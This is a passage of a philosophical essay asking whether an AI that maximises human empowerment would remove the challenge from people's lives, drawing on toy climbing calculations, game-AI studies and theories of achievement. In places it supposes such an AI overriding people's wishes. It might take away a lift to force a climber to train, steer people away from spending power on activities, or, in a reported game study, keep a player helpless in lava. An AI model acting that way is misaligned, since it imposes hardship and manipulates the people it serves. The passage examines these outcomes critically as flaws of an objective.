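Climbing takes longer than riding, so suppose the climb takes 100 steps, the lift takes no time, and the discount γ is 0.99 per step. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, the trained climber's capability for "climbed" falls from 0.9 to about 0.33, and her power with the lift falls from 1.49 to about 1.08 bits. The untrained climber has 1.01 bits, so training now adds 0.07 bits, down from 0.43 before the discount. With γ = 0.999, the trained climber has 1.41 bits, which restores most of the gain from training.

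The formula's axiom about delay doesn't prevent this, because it covers only delays that affect every goal equally, and this delay affects only the climb. The hard way to reach a result usually takes longer than the easy way, so discounting tends to count against difficulty in general.

So far the climber has had the lift and the training together, but many people practise only when they have to. If she would train only in the absence of a lift, the AI might gain by taking it away for a while. In the long-term objective *L*, with one person, ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, and no discounting of later years, the AI tries to keep the sum of 1/Σ*C*² over all years as low as possible. Leaving delay aside again, the three relevant kinds of year are:

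- a year with the lift and decayed skill, which adds 0.50;
- a year without the lift, while she trains, which adds 0.92;
- a year with the lift and trained skill, which adds 0.36.

If she keeps her skill, she therefore makes up the empowerment she lost in one year without the lift after about three more years, or about 19 more years if the AI discounts the 100 steps of the climb. An empowerment maximiser that plans far enough ahead can thus impose difficulty as well as remove it, regardless of whether she wants to become a better climber.

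The AI also needs to estimate how long it will be around. In the earlier example with two end-state goals, training was worthless once the lift existed. But if there is a one in ten chance that the lift is out of order when she wants it, she reaches the summit with probability 0.93 untrained and 0.99 trained, so training is worth 0.09 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down, so that people don't come to depend on it too much.

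In all these versions, the AI gains by providing a lift. Whether the climber keeps the ability to climb depends on three choices by the designer: which goals the AI counts, how heavily it discounts goals that take longer to reach, and whether it assumes it will always be there. Maximising empowerment does remove difficulty in the sense that the AI provides the lift, but it doesn't follow that people would lose the ability to do difficult things.

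### What Heitzig and Potham expect

Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, based on their small models, that an AI with their objective would proactively remove obstacles, open up new pathways and then get out of the way. On a mountain, for example, such an AI would build a lift.

They don't expect the AI to pile up options without limit. In one model, it decides how many options, *k*, to give a person, each of which leads for certain to a different outcome. She sometimes picks the wrong one. The probability that she picks the one she wants is

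*C* = e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1),

where β measures how reliably she chooses. Her power is log₂ (*k* × *C*^ζ). Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero shows that this is highest when

*k* ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. She then gets what she wants slightly more than half the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she would get what she wants 17 per cent of the time and have 1.5 bits.

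The limit spares people confusion, but it also counts against hard options. Suppose the same woman can choose between ten easy outings that are certain to succeed, which gives her 2.25 bits of power. An eleventh easy outing raises this to 2.29. If the eleventh option is instead the long climb, with its discounted value of 0.33, her power falls to 2.16 bits, because the longer list makes her more likely to choose wrongly and the climb adds almost nothing. An AI that drew up the list would therefore leave the climb off, though she could still go climbing if she thought of it herself.

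An AI's commitments could help the climber. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI that always takes the best action does at least as well if it commits in advance to the actions it would take anyway. If the AI might carry the climber to the top whenever she slips, she can't count on finishing a climb herself. If it promises to help only when she calls, the goal "climbed" becomes more attainable. With end-state goals the promise is pointless, because she ends up at the summit either way.

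They also describe an AI with a fixed number of buttons, each of which commits it to one way of behaving. If it maximises only the person's immediate power, it chooses the behaviours that together best cover her possible goals. It would include a "Leave me to it" button only if enough of those goals required one.

The AI also adds a small obstacle by asking people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and γ is 0.99, the AI asks her once more before it acts. This protects her from slips, but it is not really the kind of challenge Soares had in mind.

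Their "intuition", which they don't derive, is that the AI would also teach people useful skills. The climbing example suggests this is likely when the AI can't do the task for them, when doing it themselves counts as a separate goal, or when the AI may not be there. Teaching can conflict with the first prediction, because people learn from some obstacles, and an AI that removes those has to give people something else to learn from.

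In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell expects the AI to do little teaching, at least at first. He thinks influencing people with a few clever words to make them more capable and productive would be worthwhile, but that it is "likely easier for the AGI itself to do the hard work" until people upload their minds to computers. After that, he thinks the AI might do better to expand human minds than its own. On this account, the AI would do things for people first and train them later, once their own ability had become what holds them back.

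### Holding power and spending it

A real climb uses up a day, some strength and perhaps a little luck. Charlie Steiner's worry about being rewritten to want power, mentioned earlier, rested on a broader objection. He argued that an AI that wants him to be powerful opposes his doing the things he wants power for, because he might spend his power on them. He compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. The trouble with ending up in the ocean, he wrote, is that too many rivers lead there, so being in it means forgetting where one started.

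The objection applies to the climber even if the AI counts climbing as a goal. Her score depends on being able to climb, and climbing adds nothing to it apart from the practice. If one climb in a thousand is fatal, each climb puts all of her 1.49 bits at risk, whereas she keeps them by staying at home, trained and with the lift running. The AI therefore has a reason to keep her fit to climb, but would prefer that she didn't do it.

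One possible answer is that having climbed the mountain is a goal that stays achieved. A successful climb then raises *C* for that goal from 0.9 to 1, and her power from 1.49 to 1.58 bits. But "has never climbed it" is also a possible goal, and the climb puts it permanently out of reach. If the AI counts both goals, the climb lowers her power from 1.93 bits to 1.58. An AI that is meant to know nothing about what people want has no reason to include the first goal and leave out the second.

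In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell stood by his claim that power and values diverge only when people plan over short periods or discount the future steeply. He agreed that a long-term view favours saving over spending. If that is a problem, he wrote, a designer could give the AI the same discount rate as the person so that it would accept some spending, although too much discounting would make power and values diverge.

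A longer horizon seems to make the problem worse. Suppose each doubling of the climber's wealth gives her one more bit of power, and she spends a tenth of her wealth on a year in the mountains. If the rest grows at the same rate as before, she has 0.15 bits less in every later year. This adds up to 1.5 bits over ten years and 76 over five hundred, so an AI with a longer horizon objects more strongly. Cannell is right that patient people with very different aims would all begin by saving. But they save so that they can eventually pursue those aims, which a plan that only maximises power never does.

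His better reply for cases like climbing is that most activities that seem to use up power convert it into another kind. An evening with friends turns money into social standing, and a submarine trip turns it into knowledge and a good story. By this account, a climb converts time and effort into fitness, judgement and friendships, so an AI could approve of it. But how much power these things bring depends on what they are still needed for. If a machine can carry the climber anywhere and warn her of every danger, strong legs and good judgement give her much less power than they do now.

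The remaining option is Cannell's suggestion that the AI learn people's short-term values and use empowerment only for the long term. The woman could then have her year in the mountains, because the AI would have learned that she wanted the climb itself rather than the view from the top. But some people want to spend forty years on something difficult, and the AI would have to learn that too, although the empowerment objective was supposed to make learning long-term values unnecessary.

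### Fun, and power that people have earned

If fun is mostly about gaining power, an AI that maximises people's power may keep their lives challenging without being told to. Cannell believes something close to this. He describes video games as a concentrated form of empowerment and says most popular kinds of game exploit it. He also cites a 2020 study by Brendon Matusch, Jimmy Ba and Danijar Hafner as evidence that empowerment and related measures explain people's play better than the game's score does. If an AI ever redesigned people, he expects it would keep fun or improve it.

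One commenter answered that people and animals start doing things for fun long before they could know that this will make them more powerful. Cannell replied that his claim was only about how evolution produced these drives. That is plausible, but with it he concedes the commenter's main point, that people want fun for its own sake. An AI that aimed only to empower people would then be pursuing something different from what they want for themselves.

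Steiner compared Cannell's claim to one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had tried to explain human values, including the love of music, by the pleasure of discovering that something is simpler to describe than it seemed. Steiner replied that music does have this property, but an AI maximising it would not write music. Similarly, social status and intelligence are empowering, but people chose them as examples because they already liked them, not by asking what would give a person the most control.

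Games also suggest that fun depends more on gaining power than on having it. A player who begins with every weapon has at least as many options at each moment as one who collects them over twenty hours. An empowerment maximiser would give players every weapon at the start, and many would soon be bored.

There is some evidence that empowerment is connected with what players feel. *Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2017) used the measure to generate levels for a running game and asked people to think aloud as they played. It found that the measure could produce levels that players experienced in qualitatively different ways. It also mentions earlier work in which people felt frustrated by controls that gave them less empowerment. So making a player less powerful isn't enough to make a game fun, and a designer who wants a good challenge has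 to take away the right amount and kind of power.

The commenter who finds power sweeter when a person has won it raises a separate difficulty, because the formula doesn't count how a person gained her power. With end-state goals, a woman who has trained for ten years and reaches the summit nine times in ten has 0.86 bits of power. Her neighbour, who has never climbed anything but got access to a lift this morning, has 1 bit. The formula also gives almost no weight to the narrow wins against the odds that the commenter liked best. A summit that she reaches one time in twenty adds only 0.004 bits to the power she would have if she could only be at home.

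The AI would register the difference between winning something and being given it only if it counted "won it herself" as a goal, and even then that goal would carry little weight against a gift. Suppose a woman has a one in five chance of winning some great prize, such as a cure for ageing, by her own efforts. If the AI gives it to her, her capability for "has it" rises from 0.2 to 1, which adds 0.96 to the sum of squares. Her capability for "won it herself" falls from 0.2 to 0, which subtracts 0.04. A standing offer would score slightly better than a gift, since she could turn it down and keep trying. The AI therefore has a small reason to offer things rather than force them on people, but no reason to withhold them until someone has earned them.

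### Companions and villains in games

Video game designers need characters who hinder the player as well as characters who help. Christian Guckelsberger and his colleagues used empowerment to create both, so their work is the closest thing to a test of how the objective affects challenge.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) first designed a companion to help the player achieve their goals (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*). The companion was an NPC, a non-player character controlled by the computer, in a dungeon crawler, a game in which the player finds a way through a dangerous maze. Salge told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that the companion had three motivations: to stay alive, to help the player, and to sustain the player's empowerment so that the player could get what they wanted (*Games that auto create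 content including non player character behaviour*).

Two years later, the adversary followed. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, had each character choose the action with the highest expected value of

α_A × (its own empowerment) + α_P × (the player's empowerment) + α_T × (its influence on what the player senses).

The third term keeps the character close enough to affect the player. The researchers used a positive α_P for a companion and a negative one for an adversary, whose standard weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1. They also made wounded characters' actions fail more often, so that an injury lowered empowerment immediately.

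The researchers then changed the adversary's abilities and surroundings without changing its rule. In an arena with a dividing wall, an adversary that could shoot stayed in its own half and killed the player only if the player entered. When they gave more weight to the player's empowerment and less to the adversary's, it chased the player instead. On a platform surrounded by lava, an adversary that could push the player shoved them off and blocked every way back. In another level, the adversary stood among triggers for distant turrets and fired the right turret as the player passed.

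When the researchers let the adversary on the platform heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed the player just enough to prevent death and never enough for the player to get back. Keeping the player alive but helpless gave the adversary something to control, which raised its own empowerment while the player's stayed low. When the researchers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

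In these games, the helper raises the player's empowerment and the character that provides the challenge lowers it, which supports the critics' view that empowerment and challenge conflict. But an adversary that minimises empowerment doesn't provide a good challenge either. Guckelsberger and colleagues distinguish between an opponent that plays to win and a villain, whose purpose is to create an interesting challenge that the player can eventually overcome. The player can't overcome the character that keeps them half alive in the lava. To get a well-balanced challenge, the researchers suggest adjusting the weights, making the adversary over- or underestimate what it and the player can do, or changing its assumptions about how the player will act. They also expect a character that infers the player's goals to make a better adversary. Someone still has to decide how hard the game should be,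 because neither maximising nor minimising empowerment determines the right difficulty.

The evidence is thin. The 2018 study qualitatively describes what the researchers saw in a small game of their own, and it includes no data on whether players enjoyed the game. Guckelsberger's later thesis covers both kinds of character and also relies on qualitative observation, according to the abstract published by GAIG (2020), a research group on AI in games at Queen Mary University of London. The adversary also looked only three steps ahead and assumed that the player moved at random. At that range, the score couldn't reflect anything the player learned from a fight. In the climbing example, the AI has a reason to leave some difficulty in place only if it looks years ahead, expects that it may be absent, or counts the climb itself as a goal. A three-step test can't show whether a companion that looked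 further ahead would sometimes step aside and let the player fight.

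## Why some theories count difficulty as part of a good life

If an AI builds a lift up a mountain, the climber loses something only if the difficulty of the climb was good for her. Most accounts of flourishing that count such difficulty as good go back to Aristotle, although his support for this view is less straightforward than it first appears.

### Aristotle on excellence and ease

In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the highest good consists in using an excellent character rather than just having one, because someone can have an excellent character while asleep, without doing any good. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete, even if someone stronger is watching. He therefore defines flourishing as excellent activity over a complete life.

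This already counts against empowerment as a final goal, because a person who could do almost anything and does nothing is like the sleeper. Riding a lift also exercises hardly any excellence. But Book I doesn't require the activity to be difficult, so the climber could ride up and do something excellent at the top.

In Book II, Aristotle seems to require more. He says that it is harder to fight pleasure than anger, and that skill and virtue are always concerned with what is harder, because even a good result is better when it is harder to achieve. A little later he compares acting well to finding the centre of a circle. Anyone can get angry or give money away, he says, but it is hard to do so towards the right person, at the right time and to the right degree, which is why acting well is rare and admirable.

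The rest of the work casts doubt on the idea that Aristotle values difficulty for its own sake, though these remarks suggest it when read alone. He says people become just by doing just things, as they become lyre players by playing the lyre, and practice makes both easier. He judges whether someone has acquired a virtue by whether she enjoys acting on it. A person who turns down a third glass of wine isn't temperate until she is glad to do so. In Book X he ranks contemplation above every other activity, and says that people who know something spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still trying to find it out. On that view, an AI would benefit a mathematician by explaining a proof she had been looking for.

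These remarks probably fit together best if Aristotle values excellent activity, which is hard for most people and becomes easier for those who are good at it. On this reading, an AI would threaten flourishing if it kept people from practising an excellence or left them no way to use it once they had it, but not simply by making things easier. Courage is harder to fit into this account, because practice doesn't remove the danger. Aristotle says in Book III that the better a brave person's life is, the more the thought of death pains her, since she has more to lose.

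### Nussbaum on Odysseus and Calypso

Aristotle also thinks it absurd to imagine the gods signing contracts, repaying deposits or bravely facing danger. He concludes that they must spend their time in contemplation, and that the best human life resembles theirs as far as it can. Martha Nussbaum draws nearly the opposite lesson in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She begins with Homer's Odysseus, whom the goddess Calypso has kept on her island for seven years. Calypso offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays. Odysseus admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than Calypso and will grow old, but he chooses to go home to her across a dangerous sea.

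Nussbaum asks why readers want Odysseus to refuse Calypso's offer of immortality. She answers that most of what they admire in him depends on his being able to lose things. Someone who can't die can't risk his life for a friend, and beings who need nothing have little use for justice or moderation. She thinks athletics is similar, because people admire a runner for what she does with a human body, and winning a race would be no achievement for a god who can be anywhere at will.

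Nussbaum's claim is stronger than the claim that harder acts are worth more. If she is right, some good acts couldn't exist without human limits. An AI that made everybody perfectly safe would make courage impossible rather than easy, because there would be nothing to be brave about. It wouldn't do the same to mathematics, which people would still find hard.

Nussbaum distinguishes between trying to become better within a human life and trying to exchange it for another kind of life. She thinks people can fear death, fight disease and break records without wanting to have no limits at all. But it is unclear when a series of improvements adds up to such an exchange. If an AI cured one illness after another, people might end up with the immortal life Calypso offered Odysseus without ever being asked to choose it. It is also unclear how much weight the argument should carry when someone is in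 danger, since few parents would leave a hazard in the house to give their children a chance to be brave.

### Perfectionism and the value of effort

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) makes Aristotle's approach more systematic. Hurka holds that a good life develops three properties essential to human beings: a well-functioning body, theoretical rationality (shown in knowledge) and practical rationality (shown in carrying out intentions). Achieving an aim counts for more if the aim extends over more time and more people, and if many smaller aims contribute to it. Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018) adds that for Hurka both the quality and the number of a person's successes matter, and that she must have had good reason to expect her actions to work.

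Difficulty therefore matters to Hurka mostly because hard tasks tend to need elaborate plans. Building a boat by hand involves organizing hundreds of steps over two years, while asking an AI for one takes a single step. Pushing a stalled car uphill is also hard, but it has very little value by this measure. A woman who directed a dozen AI systems through a long, intricate project would rate highly, even if she never found the work a strain. Hurka's theory is fairly compatible with empowerment compared with other perfectionist theories.

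Gwen Bradford gives effort itself a much larger part. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book *Achievement*, Bradford (2016) begins with the observation that every achievement is a process that ends in a product. An acorn's growth into an oak also fits that description, so her definition adds difficulty and competence. It doesn't require a valuable product, because merely having crossed a finish line or being at the top of a mountain has no value, yet Paula Radcliffe's record-breaking marathon and the first ascent of Everest were great achievements. Arriving on Everest by helicopter isn't one, although the product is the same.

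A process is difficult because of the effort it demands of the person doing it. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most adults. Learning to drive is an achievement, but driving to the shops afterwards isn't. According to Hirji, Bradford denies in her book that difficult things have anything else in common, and leaves effort undefined, reasoning that everyone knows what it is.

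The competence condition excludes certain kinds of luck. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), a post on the philosopher John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a lottery winner, who did something extremely improbable but not through any skill. Bradford doesn't require a method that would reliably succeed, because achievements such as discovering penicillin or winning a race against many strong runners also involve a good deal of luck. The person only needs to know what she is doing well enough to deserve the credit. According to Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Bradford's book explains this as having enough justified true beliefs about the achievement. Karlan prefers to explain it by the person's abilities.

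Bradford gives a perfectionist explanation of why difficulty can make something better. She holds that it is good to exercise the capacities characteristic of human beings, and she counts the will among them. Making an effort uses the will, so doing anything difficult is good in this respect. Competence exercises reason, which is also good. Hirji reports that in Bradford's book, an achievement gains further value because will and reason work together in one process towards one product. If the product is itself valuable, as a cure for a disease is, that adds more value.

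Bradford's main example is a pair of novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual good and bad days while writing, but Jones loses his wife, house and dog, suffers from mental illness and finds every page agonising. Bradford thinks Jones's novel is clearly the greater achievement, and since the books are equally good, only the difficulty can explain why. By the same reasoning, a child who solves a simple equation may achieve as much as a mathematician who finds a new proof, if they try equally hard.

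### A theorem proved with and without AI

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem. The table applies Bradford's conditions to several ways in which she might get a proof.

| How the proof comes about | What her own process produces | Her effort | Her competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works alone for two years | The proof | Great | She understands every step |
| An AI finds references and checks her steps | The proof | Great, nearly all of it spent on the mathematics | She understands every step |
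| An AI supplies the main idea and she works out the details | The details | Moderate | Full for the details; the idea isn't hers |
| An AI proves it and she spends months learning why the proof works | Her understanding | Great | Full for the understanding, none for the discovery |
| An AI proves it and she files the result | A request | Almost none | She knows how to ask |

If a mathematician uses the AI to find sources and check her work, her achievement is nearly what it would have been alone. If the AI supplies the main idea, she has achieved something smaller than the theorem, and how much smaller depends largely on how hard the details are. A mathematician who studies a finished proof has still achieved something real, as a good student does. She has achieved nothing only if she files the result without studying it. In that case the result wasn't luck, because she could reasonably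 expect the AI to succeed, but she contributed neither effort nor any understanding of why the proof works.

Karlan separately considers whether the AI itself achieved anything, using the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. He sees no obvious sense in which playing was difficult for AlphaGo, since it could play millions of games in the time a person plays tens or hundreds. He also doubts that it has beliefs or acts for reasons, which competent causation seems to require, but he allows that some AI system might in principle. If the system that proves the theorem is like AlphaGo in these respects, the proof is nobody's achievement.

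Help doesn't have to make an achievement smaller. If the mathematician spends the same two years using the AI to work on a harder theorem, her effort, which is what Bradford counts, is unchanged. Karlan makes a similar point about skills in general, arguing that as long as people are not close to the limit of human ability, better tools and training will let them struggle at a higher level. He notes that chess players have adopted new openings from programs that none of them can beat. But this reply requires a harder theorem that she can still help prove. If the AI can prove that one alone too, her effort is still unnecessary.

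The mere existence of a better prover doesn't change the table, because her achievement depends on how she got her own proof. Karlan compares the better prover to a fighter jet, which could outpace Usain Bolt over 400 metres without making his running less of an achievement.

### Effort that adds nothing

A familiar objection to Bradford is that some effort is pointless. Washing clothes with a washboard is very difficult, so on her account it is an achievement, yet nobody seems to have a reason to start doing it. Bradford answers that people do similar things in their spare time, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily get better ones. She adds that difficulty isn't the most important good, and that a person who spends Saturday at the washboard probably has something more valuable to achieve, such as raising her children. Bradford can therefore explain why people shouldn't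 do their laundry by hand, but she has to accept that doing so would have a little value.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) concede less in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, arguing that nobody can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way to do it can be an achievement too. The disagreement matters a great deal once an AI can do nearly everything, because almost any human effort is then avoidable. When the AI offers a better boat to the woman who builds her own, she loses nothing if avoidable effort still counts. Otherwise, the offer itself may turn her two years of good work into an arbitrary burden.

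Hirji's criticism goes deeper, because in her examples more difficulty seems to leave a person with less. She borrows one from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are brother and sister in Elizabethan England, and equally gifted poets. William goes to school and then to the London theatres, and writes masterpieces. Judith does the housework, has to marry against her will, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper when she can. If she had to struggle harder than William, then on Bradford's account her achievement has the greater essential value. The account even implies that Judith achieves more in her actual life than she would have in an easier life in which she wrote better poems. Hirji thinks this is hard to believe, especially for a perfectionist, because Judith never gets to develop her talent.

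Hirji considers Bradford's replies. One is that William's poems have delighted readers for centuries, which can make his achievement more valuable overall without adding to its essential value, and intuition may not be good at distinguishing the two kinds of value. Another is that it is deeply impressive that someone in Judith's position wrote anything.

Hirji grants that Judith's achievement is impressive, but thinks it is of a different kind from William's. William's difficulties were mostly in the writing itself, while Judith's were mostly in getting to write at all and in convincing herself that writing wasn't frivolous for a woman. So her achievement is largely psychological, and it displaced a creative one. Bradford's account adds up both kinds of difficulty as though they were the same.

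Another philosopher, Hasko von Kriegstein, suggests counting a second sort of difficulty, which is how likely an average adult would be to fail. This would help explain why a gifted athlete's record is a greater achievement than a slow runner's finish after equal effort. Hirji replies that it doesn't help with Judith. Counting how few people could write like William gives him credit for advantages that she never had, while counting how few could write anything in her circumstances implies that she was better off for having been oppressed.

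Experts pose a different problem for Bradford's account. It implies that a virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice without effort has achieved nothing, while an amateur who blunders through it has achieved something. Hirji reports that Bradford accepts this and explains why it sounds wrong. The performance is impressive because it is difficult by the standards of talented violinists, but it isn't an achievement for the virtuoso. Hirji thinks the virtuoso could rightly be proud that it was easy, because the ease shows how far he has developed his skill. Bradford might reply that his real achievement was the years of practice. But if he injured his wrist just before the concert and couldn't play, he would seem to have achieved less than if he had played, even though he had done the same practice.

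Aristotle's view supports Hirji's here, since he ranks the person who acts well gladly above the one who has to force herself. She proposes replacing the difficulty condition, so that an achievement is a competently caused process that *tests the limit* of one of the person's characteristic capacities. Besides the will, she suggests, these plausibly include practical and theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability. Testing a limit often takes great effort, but sometimes it takes the right equipment or conditions instead, such as a good violin, or a quiet room and a free afternoon. Hirji admits that "testing the limit" is vague, but points out that "enough effort" is vague too.

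Her criticism seems right about Judith, and it changes what people should want from AI. An AI that did Judith's housework would remove a lot of difficulty and let her achieve more, while one that wrote her sonnets for her would remove difficulty that is part of writing poetry. An empowerment maximiser has a reason to do the housework, because that would bring many goals within Judith's reach. But if "good sonnets exist" is among the goals it counts, it also has a reason to write the sonnets, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of help.

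### Achievement among other goods

Unlike perfectionists, objective-list theorists don't offer a single explanation of why achievement, friendship and knowledge are good. When these goods conflict with each other or with health, the theorists have no formula for weighing them and rely on judgement about cases, some of which are easy.

The button mentioned earlier, which would end cancer for good, would leave thousands of researchers without the problem they have spent their careers on. Another commenter on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* thought people could manage if a handful of researchers had to go without the satisfaction and the Nobel Prize. That is surely correct. A person who dies of cancer at forty loses decades of knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as health, so even someone who thought achievement was the only good thing in life should press the button.

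The researchers would still lose something. On Bradford's account, an achievement needs a product, and a researcher who was two years from a cure would have worked for decades without producing one. Hirji describes a scientist who misses a discovery because a jealous colleague contaminated her samples, and so never fully expresses her ability as a scientist. The button would affect the researcher in the same way, and she would be right to be sad about that even while hoping that somebody presses it.

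A button for everything is harder to judge. The commenter who introduced the cancer button wanted AI to solve every problem above some threshold of importance as soon as possible. Each press might be as clearly right as the first, but together they would leave people with only unimportant problems. If the importance of a result adds to the value of achieving it, as many list theorists believe, people would gradually lose the chance to make the greatest achievements.

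In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread at the thought that machines will one day do all the work, and asks whether such a world would really be worse. He first notes that there are only so many things to discover, and that nobody can be the first to discover what someone else already has. But he has come to think that the value of a discovery lies in what it brings about. If an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because Fleming was the one who relieved human suffering.

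The example shows that coming first matters very little. It doesn't show that discovery matters only for its results, because the alien told Fleming nothing and he still worked it out for himself. To test whether working it out has any value, we would have to compare Fleming with a man who found the recipe in the alien's notebook and saved just as many lives. Bradford would say Fleming achieved more, and many people would probably agree. Lederman goes some way towards this view when he allows that understanding some truths is good in itself even if a machine understood them first, but the man could also get that understanding from the notebook.

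By contrast, Lederman thinks service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, is good in itself and makes the life of the person who does it go better, so a world in which machines met every need would have lost something. He mentions the young Karl Marx, who held that people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need. But Lederman doesn't think this loss would outweigh the gains. He argues that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for the loss. He writes that it would be a strange narcissism to lament the end of other people's disease and need because it deprives you of "the chance to be a hero".

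He still expects to grieve, and compares his grief to that of old people in his wife's home valley in the Italian Alps, where local dialects are dying out along with their many words for chestnuts. The old people mourn this but don't want to return to the days when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

This argument is persuasive about disease and hunger, where the need is much worse than the service is good, but less so about small needs. Lederman discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might come to leave child-rearing to robots, since a robot would never snap at a child. Lederman replies that the value people get from helping each other with small things might outweigh the harm of doing them less well than a machine could. If so, an AI that took over every small kindness would reduce two goods on the list, achievement and friendship, for modest improvements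 in comfort. List theorists should all press the cancer button, but they would have good reason to object to an AI that did this.

### Challenge and suffering

Someone can value difficulty without valuing hardship in general. Aristotle says that nobody would call a person who lived through the greatest misfortunes happy, except to defend a thesis at all costs. Hirji regards Judith's circumstances as unjust, and Nussbaum wants people to keep fighting disease.

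Bradford's theory is the most vulnerable to the charge, since it implies that Jones's bereavement makes his novel more valuable. But it implies only that the novel is a greater achievement, not that Jones is better off overall, since he has also lost his wife. Similarly, a woman who learns to walk again after a stroke has achieved something remarkable, but it doesn't follow that she was lucky to have the stroke. The theory still implies that a hardship does some good whenever it makes a person try harder. Bradford can reply that this good is nearly always small compared with the harm.

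A challenge is part of something a person is trying to do and could succeed at, while much suffering simply happens to her. Severe pain often leaves people too exhausted to attempt anything, so an AI that relieved it would give them more opportunity for achievement. Mountaineering involves both challenge and suffering. An AI could treat frostbite and warn of avalanches while leaving the climb as steep as before. Bradford would not object as far as effort is concerned, but Nussbaum might, because a climb on which nobody can get hurt needs stamina but very little courage. Whether a safe world could keep everything people admire in mountaineers therefore depends on whether Bradford or Nussbaum is right about what makes such challenges valuable.

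### The severance problem and the achievement gap

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher uses the term "severance problem" for the concern that automation cuts the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. He considers most jobs bad for the people who have them, but he worries about what remains for people when machines also make the discoveries and cure the diseases.

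Danaher and Nyholm work this out in detail for the workplace. They call the result an achievement gap: the work still produces something valuable, but the people involved can claim little of it as their achievement. It mirrors the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and there is no one whom it would be fair to blame. How great an achievement is depends, in their view, on four things:

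- how valuable the output is;
- how far the person caused it other than by luck;
- what it cost her in effort, time and attention, including years of training;
- how voluntary her commitment was.

They count the value of the output directly, which Bradford doesn't do when she assesses an achievement's essential value. They also count what a runner puts into training, so a professional who runs a marathon comfortably can still achieve more than an exhausted amateur.

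When a machine fully replaces a worker, she can no longer achieve anything in that job. More often people go on working alongside the machines, and Danaher and Nyholm use a car factory to describe three ways this can happen. People may design the car and let robots build it, they may repair the robots, or they may build a car that an algorithm has designed, following its instructions. Those who repair the robots move into a supporting role, like a touring musician's road crew. Those who follow the algorithm's plan lose the creative part of the work, as do Amazon warehouse workers who collect orders along a route chosen by software. Designers keep the most opportunity for achievement, but only a small elite get these jobs, and even they may lose some of it. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, didn't work out its winning moves and were as surprised by them as everyone else.

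In all these arrangements, automation tends to reduce how much of the result the worker causes and how much effort she puts in, because it is usually meant to save labour. Danaher and Nyholm consider the objection that the effort may shift to other tasks. An Uber driver no longer has to find customers or plan routes, but may drive longer hours and work harder for good ratings. They answer that this extra effort often adds nothing to the achievement, because it results from low pay and goes into less valuable tasks. They don't think automation has much effect on whether work is voluntary, because most people have to work anyway.

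The severance problem concerns how much of the work between a person's choice and the outcome is her own, and an AI can increase her power by taking over all of that work. A mathematician who can have any theorem proved by asking has a goal-attainment capability close to 1 for "this theorem has a proof", and her requests fully determine which proofs appear. She is therefore very powerful by either measure, even though she has contributed almost nothing to any of the proofs.

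Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the thesis is ambiguous. Its weak version, which holds only that automation may create such gaps, is easy to accept and not very alarming, since a person who loses one source of achievement may find another, at work or outside it. Showing that people will achieve less overall would require comparing what they lose with what they take up instead, and Danaher and Nyholm's examples cover only part of that comparison.

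Karlan also doubts that machines make human achievement worthless or too easy. When Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, he said that even as the number one he would face "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan replies that most of the value was in the games Lee played, and very little in being the best Go player, human or machine. He takes more seriously the possibility that people will stop pursuing some valuable achievements altogether. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, now does work that used to take molecular biologists great skill. Biologists can still learn that skill for its own sake, but universities paid for it because it was useful, and they probably won't keep paying. An achievement can therefore disappear without losing its value, because nobody can afford to pursue it.

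Karlan expects the losses to be unequal. People with money will have the best AI tools and the time to use them on something difficult, so they will be in William's position, while others who try just as hard will be in Judith's. Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining people's power favours whoever has least, so it would give an AI a reason to help the people in Judith's position first. But the rule measures what they can bring about, so an AI could meet it equally well by giving them the time to write or by handing them the poems.

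## Pleasure, desire and life satisfaction without difficulty

If somebody handed Judith a book of finished sonnets, she might be delighted, but Bradford and Hirji would still think she had missed an achievement. On a subjective-welfare view, whether she has missed anything depends on how she feels, what she wants, or how she judges her life. These views therefore give no general answer to whether an AI that removes difficulty makes people worse off.

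### Pride without the struggle

For a hedonist, a struggle is good or bad only because of the experiences it causes. *The Elements of Well-Being* explains that, on this view, the collapse of a life project doesn't in itself lower a person's welfare, because how her life feels may depend on whether she believes she has succeeded, but not on whether she has. Removing difficulty doesn't in itself lower welfare either. If an AI could give the boat builder the absorption of her evenings in the workshop and the pride of the launch, she could skip the two years of work and be no worse off.

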